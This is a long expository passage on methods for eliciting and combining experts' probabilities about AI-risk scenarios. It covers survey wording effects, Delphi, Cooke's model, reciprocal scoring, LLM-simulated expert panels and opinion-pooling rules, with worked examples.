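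Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that the probabilities people give also depend on how the listed options divide up the possibilities, an effect known as partition dependence. They suggest that people start by giving every option an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they believe. The effect appeared in five studies, both for events and for quantities divided into ranges. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis showed it too.

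Earlier experiments by Fox and Rottenstreich changed only the wording of the question. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven. In a study with 94 people, 49% of those given the second kind of wording answered with exactly the equal share, such as one in seven, compared with 19% of those given the first kind. In another study, 73 people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated a candidate's chance of getting a job. The median estimate was 40% with the yes-or-no wording and 23% with the wording that brought the other candidates to mind.

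These small studies from 2003 have mostly replicated. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of them with 603 Americans and again found effects on most of the probability judgments, including those about the job candidate, though the effects were weaker than in the original studies. They found no consistent effect when people had to choose between bets, so wording may change the probabilities people state more than it changes what they do.

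A simple model shows what this means for a list of scenarios. It treats each stated probability as a mixture of the person's own view and an equal share, an approach that *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* also takes. With n options and a weight w on equal shares,

stated probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × own view.

The study of the job candidate suggests a weight of at least a third, because the equal shares under its two wordings were less than 50 points apart and the medians differed by 17. Since the replication found weaker effects, suppose the weight is 30%. If the analyst's own view is 20% for a deal, 50% for a race and 30% for neither, the model predicts these answers:

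| Scenario | Own view | Three options | "Race" split in two | "Deal" split in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal | 20% | 24% | 21.5% | 29% |
| Race | 50% | 45% | 50% | 42.5% |
| Neither | 30% | 31% | 28.5% | 28.5% |

The designer of the form can move the probability given to "race" between 42.5% and 50% by choosing which scenario to split. The second list matches the analyst's own 50% only by coincidence, because "race" takes up two of its four entries.

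The total risk of harm is less sensitive to how the options are divided. With her risks of 5%, 20% and 10%, it is 13.3% for the three options and 13.9% with the race split in two, provided both kinds of race are equally dangerous. An arbitrary list therefore distorts estimates of the overall danger less than it distorts judgments about which scenario to prepare for.

The 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers may show the same effect. Three of the six scenarios on its list were takeover scenarios, so equal shares would have given them 50% in total, and they got 49%. That could be a coincidence, since most individual answers were far from equal. But if equal shares had a weight of 30% in the respondents' answers, a list with a single takeover scenario and the same three others would have lowered the takeover share by 7.5 points.

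The model also suggests that the 25% those researchers gave to "other" may understate how incomplete they thought their list was. A catch-all option gets only one equal share, however many futures it contains. With a weight of 30% on equal shares, a stated 25% corresponds to a belief of 29%. Similarly, in earlier experiments with fault trees, which list the ways a machine might fail, people did not add enough to "all other problems" when the experimenters left out some of the named causes.

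Attempts to remove partition dependence have had limited success. In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure. Their ranges still depended on the list of outcomes, though some people widened theirs to cover the probabilities that two different lists would suggest. Another experiment, on sharing out financial aid among income groups, tried showing people that the division was arbitrary. Participants saw both ways of dividing up the incomes and drew one at random, but the division they drew still affected how they shared out the money. The work on interior additivity offers a method designed to reduce the effect, but it is for continuous quantities, such as the year in which AGI arrives, and not for categories such as a deal, a race or neither.

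### Percentages and "1 in X"

Much the largest effect of format on an AI-related question comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 survey of the public. When people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they gave it as a "1 in X" chance, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is

0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000

times as high as the second. The two versions also differed in the example probabilities they presented, so the format may not be responsible for the whole gap.

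A percentage scale makes it awkward to give a very small answer. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in 100,000 has to write 0.001%, and people who think in whole percentages can choose only between 0% and 1%. Few people believe extinction is impossible, so many choose 1%. If everyone in a group believes the chance is one in 100,000, but half write 0% and half write 1%, their average is 0.5%, which is 500 times what they believe.

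The floor matters less to an average when some people give high answers. If half of a group believes the chance is one in a million and the other half believes it is 10%, their average is about 5%, and rounding the tiny answers up to 1% raises it only to 5.5%. The floor changes the median much more when most of the group thinks the risk is tiny.

A "1 in X" scale allows arbitrarily small probabilities, but the answers people give on it are not necessarily accurate. A respondent who only wants to say that extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% on a percentage scale and "1 in 10 million" on a "1 in X" scale, without having either number in mind. The 1982 forecasters chose from nine categories, running from "less than .01%" to "50% or more". Someone who simply picked the middle category would have answered 2%, compared with 50% at the middle of an ordinary percentage scale.

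Experts may be less susceptible to this effect. A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected it to be smaller in the institute's tournament because most of the experts already had a view of the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The LEAP panel's results offer some support, since its median expert put the risk of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow, well below the floor. But the LEAP experts were not randomly assigned to the two formats, and the same commenter noted that very little research has been done on forecasting low probabilities.

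### AI Impacts' surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has experimented with wording on a much larger group of specialists. Its methods *FAQ* lists surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group collected answers for the fourth survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, describes those results. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

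Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would become possible. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, leaving aside tasks such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. Other respondents, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, got a question about the full automation of labour. The years in which each reaches a 50% chance were:

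| Survey | Machines can do every task | All occupations can be automated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do the tasks that make up any occupation, so the date for automating all occupations should be no later than the date for every task. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and the questions may contribute. "All occupations" may make people think of the hardest jobs to automate, while "every task" remains abstract. Anyone who quotes the 2042 date on its own leaves out the effect of the wording. Changing the question moves the date by 56 years, far more than the five years that the every-task date moved between the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

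AI Impacts also varies how it asks about dates. It gives some people a probability, such as 50%, and asks by what year the event will be that likely. It gives others a year and asks for the probability. Both questions describe the same curve of probability against time, so the answers should agree. Giving a 50% chance by 2042 and a 30% chance by 2045 would be a contradiction, because anything that happens by 2042 has also happened by 2045. In AI Impacts' earlier surveys, answers to the fixed-year questions generally implied later dates.

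The surveys' most quoted figures concern extinction. In the fourth survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average was 18.3%. The median in 2023 was 5%, which makes it look as if concern doubled in a year.

Most people answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. Portfolio reports that in the fourth survey, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10% across three wordings of the question. If two or three in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have been lower, perhaps as low as 5%. In the 2023 survey, according to the news site DailyAI, the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the wording. AI Impacts described those answers as consistent, which is reasonable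 for a 14-point spread in the share of worried researchers. But the range includes 50%, so the wording alone can determine whether the median reaches 10%.

A 2022 survey produced a result similar to the one about Poland. The median probability was 5% when the question asked about AI causing human extinction or a similar loss of power, and 10% when it asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. However, different people answered the two questions, and the median was so close to the boundary between two round numbers that a small chance difference between the groups could have produced the gap.

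The 2023 survey included a version of the question limited to the next 100 years, which should get lower answers than one with no deadline. One reader discussing *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* thought the time limit might explain part of the difference between the wordings, but found it far-fetched that much of the risk lay more than a century away.

Answers also depend on whether the question mentions an outcome. Portfolio cites a study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers described their main concern about AI in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, 46% rated a very powerful AI with badly set goals as a substantial or extreme concern when they saw it on a list. The samples and questions differ, and a person can worry about something without naming it as their main concern. Still, a list of scenarios shows people futures they might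 not have raised themselves.

### A questionnaire that allows for these effects

A questionnaire about three scenarios (a deal, a race, or neither) could describe each outcome without its causes. If the role of a cyberattack matters, the same respondent should estimate the chance of a treaty, the chance of a cyberattack, and then the chance of both. In the health survey, asking about the two parts before the combination halved the number of errors. For small probabilities, respondents could write "1 in X" and see the matching percentage beside it. For dates, they could estimate both the probability of the event by a fixed year and the year by which it reaches a fixed probability, then revise any answers that conflict.

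Of these measures, only the question about both parts has good experimental support here, and that support comes from students estimating the health of a group of men. Asking in how many of 1,000 possible futures a treaty would be signed resembles the question about 100 men, but respondents can't picture 1,000 futures as easily as 100 men. Showing two formats for small probabilities may only lead people to copy the accompanying example.

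To deal with partition dependence, the designer could give half of the respondents the list of three and the other half the list with "race" split in two. In the example, the two groups would give the race 45% and 50%. Its equal share is a third on one list and a half on the other, so the weight on equal shares is

w = (0.50 − 0.45) / (1/2 − 1/3) = 0.30,

and the respondents' own view is

(0.45 − 0.30 × 1/3) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.50.

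This recovers the 50% exactly because the example assumes that the model is right, that everyone has the same weight, and that the groups don't differ by chance. If individual answers typically differ from their average by 20 points, the designer needs about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift. Even then, the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 8.5 points, which puts the weight between 9% and 51% and people's own view between 46% and 57%. The correction would therefore be rough at best, and it would need testing on forecasts of this kind before anyone relied on it.

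The LEAP panel's 339 experts are too few for such a comparison, and most panels are much smaller. Organisers can still ask every expert to fill in both lists and explain any difference, much as expert protocols use feedback and discussion. This may not remove the lists' influence. In the experiment on financial aid, participants knew about both lists and were still influenced by the one they drew, although they did not have to answer using each list and reconcile the two answers.

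## Procedures for eliciting judgements from a group

Even with a better questionnaire, each respondent relies only on their own knowledge. One panellist may understand arms-control inspections and another the chip trade, but neither hears the other's reasons. Researchers have devised several procedures that let experts learn from one another without letting the most senior or most confident decide the answer.

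### Delphi and IDEA

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe its usual steps:

1. The experts read the same briefing. Each gives an estimate with written reasons, without consulting the others.
2. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates, including the reasons behind the highest and lowest.
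3. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle.

Three rounds of elicitation typically take three to four months. Several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 risk study of five power plants.

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Gene Rowe and George Wright, 1999) reviews experiments on the Delphi method. Delphi groups were more accurate than the averaged judgements of people who had not interacted in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with groups that simply talked, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Researchers can measure accuracy only on questions with known answers, so these results are weaker evidence about forecasts for 2035.

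Agreement at the end of a Delphi study can mislead. Suppose five experts put the chance of a US–China deal at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. After seeing a summary of the group's answers, they change them to 15%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The median is still 20%, but the gap between the highest and lowest answers has shrunk from 55 points to 15. If nobody offered new evidence, the experts know no more than before, but a reader who sees only the last round will think they know more than they do. Organisers should therefore publish the first round too.

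The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified version of the Delphi method. Experts investigate the question and answer it privately, then discuss their differences openly without having to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates, usually by averaging.

For quantities, the protocol asks each expert for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in the range. The nonprofit SaferAI adopted this four-part question in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) because it is meant to reduce overconfidence. Experts choose a range and then say how sure they are of it, rather than producing a range to fit a preset confidence level.

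Organisers can then stretch everyone's range to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert expects inspectors to visit 40 data centres in a treaty's first year and is 50% confident that the number will be between 30 and 60. To get an 80% range, the organisers multiply the distance from her best guess to each end of the range by 80/50, which gives 24 to 72. The method is crude because it assumes that doubling the confidence always doubles the width of the range.

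A range is harder to interpret for the probability of a single event. The deal either enters into force or it doesn't, so there is no true percentage that could fall between 10% and 30%. An expert who gives that range can only be expressing how far she thinks further evidence might change her estimate.

### The Sheffield framework

The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield framework to produce one answer that the whole group agrees on. Each expert again begins by privately writing down a plausible range, a median and usually quartiles. A facilitator displays the resulting curves, and the group discusses why they differ. The experts then agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The facilitator fits a curve to that answer and checks with the group that its consequences look right.

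Experts can agree on what probability the imaginary observer would give without adopting it themselves. Suppose four experts each give a deal a 10% probability and a fifth, who has negotiated export controls, gives it 40%. The median is 10% and the average is 16%. If the fifth expert explains convincingly why China might accept inspections, the group could agree that the observer would say 25%, even though no expert has adopted that figure.

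The same flexibility makes the result hard to audit. The group has in effect given the negotiator half the weight, since 25% is halfway between 10% and 40%, but it has stated no rule for choosing that weight. Another group with the same opinions might settle on 12%. A persuasive speaker can also affect what everyone thinks an impartial observer would believe, so the result depends heavily on the facilitator.

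### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, which he set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), uses a test to assess the group's members instead of relying on the group's judgement of them. Before the real questions, each expert answers test questions about quantities in the field. The analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, experts state a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. Of the true values, 5% should fall below an expert's 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

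Write p for these expected shares and s for the shares that the expert actually gets over N questions. The mismatch is

D = sum of s × ln(s / p),

and the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2 × N × D. In words: it is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly through bad luck alone. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that luck is a poor excuse.

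The information score rewards narrow ranges. The analyst finds an interval wide enough to cover everyone's answers to a question, with a margin on either side, and writes r for the share of it that lies between each pair of the expert's percentiles. The score is

sum of p × ln(p / r),

averaged over the questions. Suppose the whole interval runs from 0 to 100 and expert A gives 30, 50 and 70. The four values of r are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so A's information is

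2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.3) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.2) = 0.551.

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and is zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. With 20 test questions, a cutoff of 0.05, and ranges of constant width (40 points for A, 20 for B, 10 for C), three invented experts might score as follows:

| Expert | True answers below the 5th percentile, 5th–50th, 50th–95th, above the 95th | Calibration | Information | Weight |
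|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.974 | 0.551 | 64% |
| B | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.266 | 1.146 | 36% |
| C | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.758 | 0% |

C is the most precise of the three but gets no weight, because eight of the 20 correct answers fell outside C's ranges, when only two should have. Calibration usually affects the weights more than information does. Here, C's information score is three times A's, but A's calibration score is about 160 times C's. If A gives a deal a 20% probability, B 40% and C 5%, the weighted average is 27%, compared with 22% with equal weights.

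The weights are bound to look good on the questions used to set them, so they need to be tested on other questions. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies. For each study, they set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, on a score that multiplies calibration by information. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that strong would be about 0.001.

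The advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but less well calibrated. Someone who mainly fears being surprised by a catastrophe could therefore reasonably prefer equal weights.

The decision analyst Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that the method's apparent success depended on using the same test questions to weight the experts and to score the result. When he held out one question at a time, he found no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that this test is unfair to his method because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight, and the test then scores the combination on that question. His reply has merit, but it also shows how much the weights can depend on a single question when there are few questions.

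Weighting experts by performance sometimes hardly changes the combined estimate. In a 2019 study, Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's method to ask 22 specialists how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Lorenz and Fritz report that for 2050 under strong warming, the performance-weighted median was close to the equally weighted one, at about 120 millimetres.

### Test questions for AI governance

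A panel on AI governance would need test questions that draw on the same knowledge as the real questions but whose answers the experts don't know. Some could be historical, such as how many months each past arms-control treaty took to enter into force after it was signed. Others could be forecasts that resolve within weeks, such as how many chip export licences a government will grant next quarter. Someone who predicts AI benchmarks well may predict diplomacy badly, so the analyst could score experts separately on the two subjects and use each score to weight their judgements only on the matching part of a scenario.

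A company or institute can also run an experiment on AI, keep the result secret, and have experts predict it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes such a case from mid-2025, when Active Site was running a randomised trial of whether access to language models makes people better at laboratory work. Superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology did.

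At a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants considered using skilled forecasters instead of domain experts, but some doubted that general forecasting skill would carry over to such a technical and novel field. That skill did carry over in the Active Site trial, but predicting the outcome of a trial that ends within months is much closer to ordinary forecasting than predicting a treaty in 2035.

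Relating the trial to the real question required judgement. Forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, the risk of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. A test question can identify the forecasters who understand laboratory work, but not those who are right about that factor of two.

### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Cooke's method uses people's performance on one set of questions to decide how much to trust their answers to another. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) instead aims to reward careful answers to the real question. It divides skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. The LEAP panel's question about how its members would vote relies on a similar idea.

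The method assumes that forecasters expect the other team to be skilled and hard-working, and to reach the same conclusion if it does the work. Each person's best guess about the other team is then also their best guess about the truth. In a simplified version of Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster who cares about truth with weight a and about the prize with weight b reports

(a × her own estimate + b × her guess of the others' forecast) / (a + b).

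A forecaster who can win a prize for matching another team's forecast has a reason to misreport her own belief. If she puts the probability of a deal at 30% but expects the other team to say 20%, and she cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she will report 22.5%. Private information causes the same problem, because she has an incentive to ignore an article that the other team hasn't seen. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

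The researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who made forecasts in early June 2021 about ten outcomes on 30 June, such as the oil price and the number of Covid cases in India. They offered one group prizes for accuracy, offered another prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and told a third that nobody would score its answers. The median error scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the unscored group. On a measure that also covered the ranges people gave, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group, at −0.51 against −0.61.

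The superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing for accuracy prizes. The experiment therefore shows that people will work hard to predict the forecasts of a panel that is trying to be accurate, but not what happens when two teams try only to predict each other's forecasts.

In an August 2020 study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under 11 policies and two bundles of policies. The researchers told them to imagine each policy taking effect immediately with nothing else changed, to separate the policy's effect from the circumstances in which governments tend to adopt it. The same instruction would help when forecasting the effects of an AI treaty. The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

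But the forecasts of deaths were far too low. The median across both teams was 280,000 for 2020, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and actual deaths had reached nearly three times that by the end of September. Two teams that share a mistaken assumption, such as that vaccines will soon end the epidemic, can match each other closely and collect their prizes. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a later survey admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

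Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, offers a reward that doesn't favour the majority. Respondents choose an answer and also predict what share of the group will choose each one. An answer then scores

ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. People therefore do well if their answer turns out to be more common than the group expected.

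Suppose 30% of a large panel thinks a deal is more likely than not. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so this minority predicts that 40% of the panel will answer "likely", while everyone else predicts 15%. The geometric mean of all the panel's predictions is about 20%, so answering "likely" scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.4. "Unlikely" scores about −0.1, because its actual share is 70% and its predicted share is 77%. The minority is not penalised for its view here, whereas reciprocal scoring would have drawn its answers towards the median.

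Prelec's result assumes a very large group whose members would agree on how opinions are distributed if they set their own aside. On a panel of eight, one person's answer changes the share giving that answer by 12.5 percentage points, so the score is mostly noise.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method mainly with recognition questions, in which people say whether they have heard of something. Karger and colleagues credit a later test by Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, with showing that the method makes answers to online surveys more honest. The scoring can encourage only honesty, so if nearly everyone sincerely but wrongly believes that a deal is impossible, their answers will still be wrong.

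In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for risks to humanity's survival. They argue that the expected number of lives saved would be enormous even if better forecasts helped only with planning one to five years ahead. The case for the method is stronger for comparing policies than for estimating the total risk, because the Covid teams agreed on how policies compared and later studies partly supported their judgements.

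### Two panels on AI risk

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Participants then answered again assuming that language models had reached certain capabilities, and again with various safeguards in place. The institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the design.

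*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert's initial forecast was 0.3% a year. The forecast rose to 1.5% if models had several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and governments made sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders.

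Asking the same people all three questions strengthens the design, because differences between respondents can't explain the changes in their answers. But it also makes the study's purpose obvious to them. Someone who has just written 1.5% and then reads about safeguards knows which way the next answer should move, so the direction of the change is less informative than its size.

In August 2025, the institute and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a pilot study on AI that speeds up AI research. Eight experts, who had worked on machine learning or on forecasting AI, and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that progress would triple in speed, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would contain as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress in "effective compute", which counts a better algorithm as the extra computing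 power that developers would have needed without it.

The median expert gave this 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups then assumed that AI could outdo human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the experts moved to 20.5% and the superforecasters to 18%, which closed most of the gap.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the consequences. The questionnaire covered four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in a single year. The experts' median was over 18% for each, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed that progress had tripled or risen tenfold. The pattern was similar for Carlsmith's chain, where superforecasters roughly agreed about the early steps but disagreed about whether people could still cope.

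Some of this disagreement may arise because the two groups interpreted the condition differently. The experts mostly took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on that. A discussion round could show whether the groups still disagree when they have the same scenario in mind. METR also warns that some of the medians are fragile, because participants' answers to several questions differed by multiple orders of magnitude.

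### SaferAI's human and simulated experts

SaferAI went further and tried to estimate whole chains of harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. In each, the expected yearly damage is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

SaferAI started from figures for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. Experts then estimated how each factor in a risk model would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given test task. One model, of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, used ten factors and five tasks, so each expert had 50 sets of estimates to make in each of two rounds. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters led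 the discussion.

The nine participants disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One gave an estimate that was a third of the starting figure, which suggests that he or she had overlooked that figure.

Nine models would have required thousands of estimates, so for the rest SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five invented expert personas. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their quantities were up to 70% lower. Such gaps multiply. If two quantities are each 70% too low, the total is

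0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

of what it should be. The humans' estimate of how much AI increases total risk was indeed more than ten times as high in some comparisons. Nobody knows whose was nearer the truth. But the simulated experts sometimes expected less damage from an AI that could solve a harder task, although SaferAI had told them that such an AI could also solve all the easier ones. That is a mistake on any view of the risk.

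Lorenz and Fritz reran the ransomware study with experts simulated by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and found that they had misunderstood a question. The briefing gave a 30% chance that victims pay and an average payment of $550,000 by those who do. The question was about the $550,000, but most of the simulated experts started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median. Recalling a human panel to check how its members understood a question would cost more.

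How closely a language model agrees with human experts depends on which experts it is compared with. SaferAI's pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had two panels, whose estimates of attackers' chances of success differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one panel, so it must have been at least 11.6 points from the other.

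Five personas also provide much less independent information than five experts. In the ransomware study, personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by 0.5 after feedback, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points and then by 4.4. A panel of personas on one model will therefore reach a near-consensus that reflects little more than that model's estimate.

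### Language models on ordinary questions and on scenarios

Language models have become very good at ordinary forecasting. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's running test. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters had still clearly beaten the bots in Metaculus's comparisons, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

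A finding of parity means only that the test detected no difference between two forecasters, who may still differ. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human side of the comparison dates from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the institute itself plans a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026.

Entrants receive the current prediction market price on some of ForecastBench's questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten that price, after allowing for chance successes among so many. A system can therefore do well on those questions by copying the price. There is no actively traded market on a verified slowdown in 2035, so a forecaster judging that question has no such price to copy.

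Another difference is how much practice is possible. Start-ups give their forecasting systems only the information available before a past event, compare the forecast with what happened, and adjust the system. They can do this thousands of times with questions about elections and oil prices, but there is no past case of two states agreeing to cap AI training runs.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that ForecastBench contains only yes-or-no questions, whereas a set of scenarios needs several probabilities that sum to 100%. Planners also need conditional probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to the blog's author expected gradual improvement and thought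 the models were still behind top superforecasters.

Lorenz and Fritz provide some direct evidence on how accuracy declines. Their simulated panels predicted AI systems' scores on cybersecurity tests, and the two leading models were off by only 4.5 to 6.1 points on average. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and tests, the correlation between predicted and true scores fell to 0.30 on one test and turned negative on the other two, so the panels had been relying heavily on prior information about those systems. For sea-level rise under strong warming, the same two models' estimates for 2050 were about half the human experts' figure, and their estimates for 2300 differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

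Participants in the 2026 workshop thought that simulated experts should at least go through a structured process such as Delphi. That would preserve a record of their reasons, but feedback between copies of one model can't reveal an error that all the copies share. A panel drawn from several companies' models would be somewhat better, and first-round disagreement between the models is a better measure of uncertainty than the agreement they reach later. But the models have learned from much of the same text. If that text is wrong about how governments behave in an AI race, reciprocal scoring between two panels of models would reward them for agreeing on the mistake.

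## The mathematics of combining several people's probabilities

The organisers of a forecasting panel often want to report one probability for each claim. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of some AI disaster at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 5% and 30%. Their average is 7.3% and their median is 1%. A government might spend heavily on a 7.3% risk and ignore a 1% risk, although both figures summarise the same answers.

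### Four pooling rules

Write p for a person's probability and w for the weight on that person. The weights sum to 1 and are usually equal, though organisers can base them on test scores, as Cooke does. Four rules are common:

- **Linear pool.** Take the weighted average, which means adding up w × p over everyone.
- **Logarithmic pool.** For each scenario in a partition, raise every person's p to the power w and multiply the results. Then divide each scenario's product by the sum of all the products, so that the pooled probabilities sum to 1.
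- **Geometric mean of odds.** Multiply the odds, p / (1 − p), of all n people, take the nth root, and turn the result back into a probability, as Bates did with his simulated risks.
- **Median.** Take the middle answer.

With equal weights and only two outcomes, the logarithmic pool and the geometric mean of odds give the same answer. For the five forecasters, the odds are about 0.0010, 0.0030, 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.4286. Their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is 0.0147, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.4%.

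The average is so much higher because it depends on differences between probabilities, whereas the geometric mean depends on ratios between odds. The forecaster who said 30% contributes six of the average's 7.3 points. Changing one answer at a time shows what each rule responds to:

| Change | Average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 1% | 1.4% |
| 30% becomes 3% | 1.9% | 1% | 0.9% |
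| 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 7.3% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% becomes 0% | 7.3% | 1% | 0% |

A single zero therefore works as a veto under the geometric mean. If one person says 0% and another says 100%, the rule gives no answer, which is why Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, define the logarithmic pool only for people who give every possibility some chance. An organiser can replace the zero with a small number, but the result depends heavily on which number they choose. One in 10,000 gives a pooled figure of 0.9%, and one in a billion gives 0.09%. The person who wrote 0% on a percentage form may only have meant "well below 1%".

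The choice of rule hardly matters for middling probabilities. *AI 2040* includes probabilities for Plan D from five of its authors, ranging from 25% to 50%. Their average is 33%, their median is 30%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 32%.

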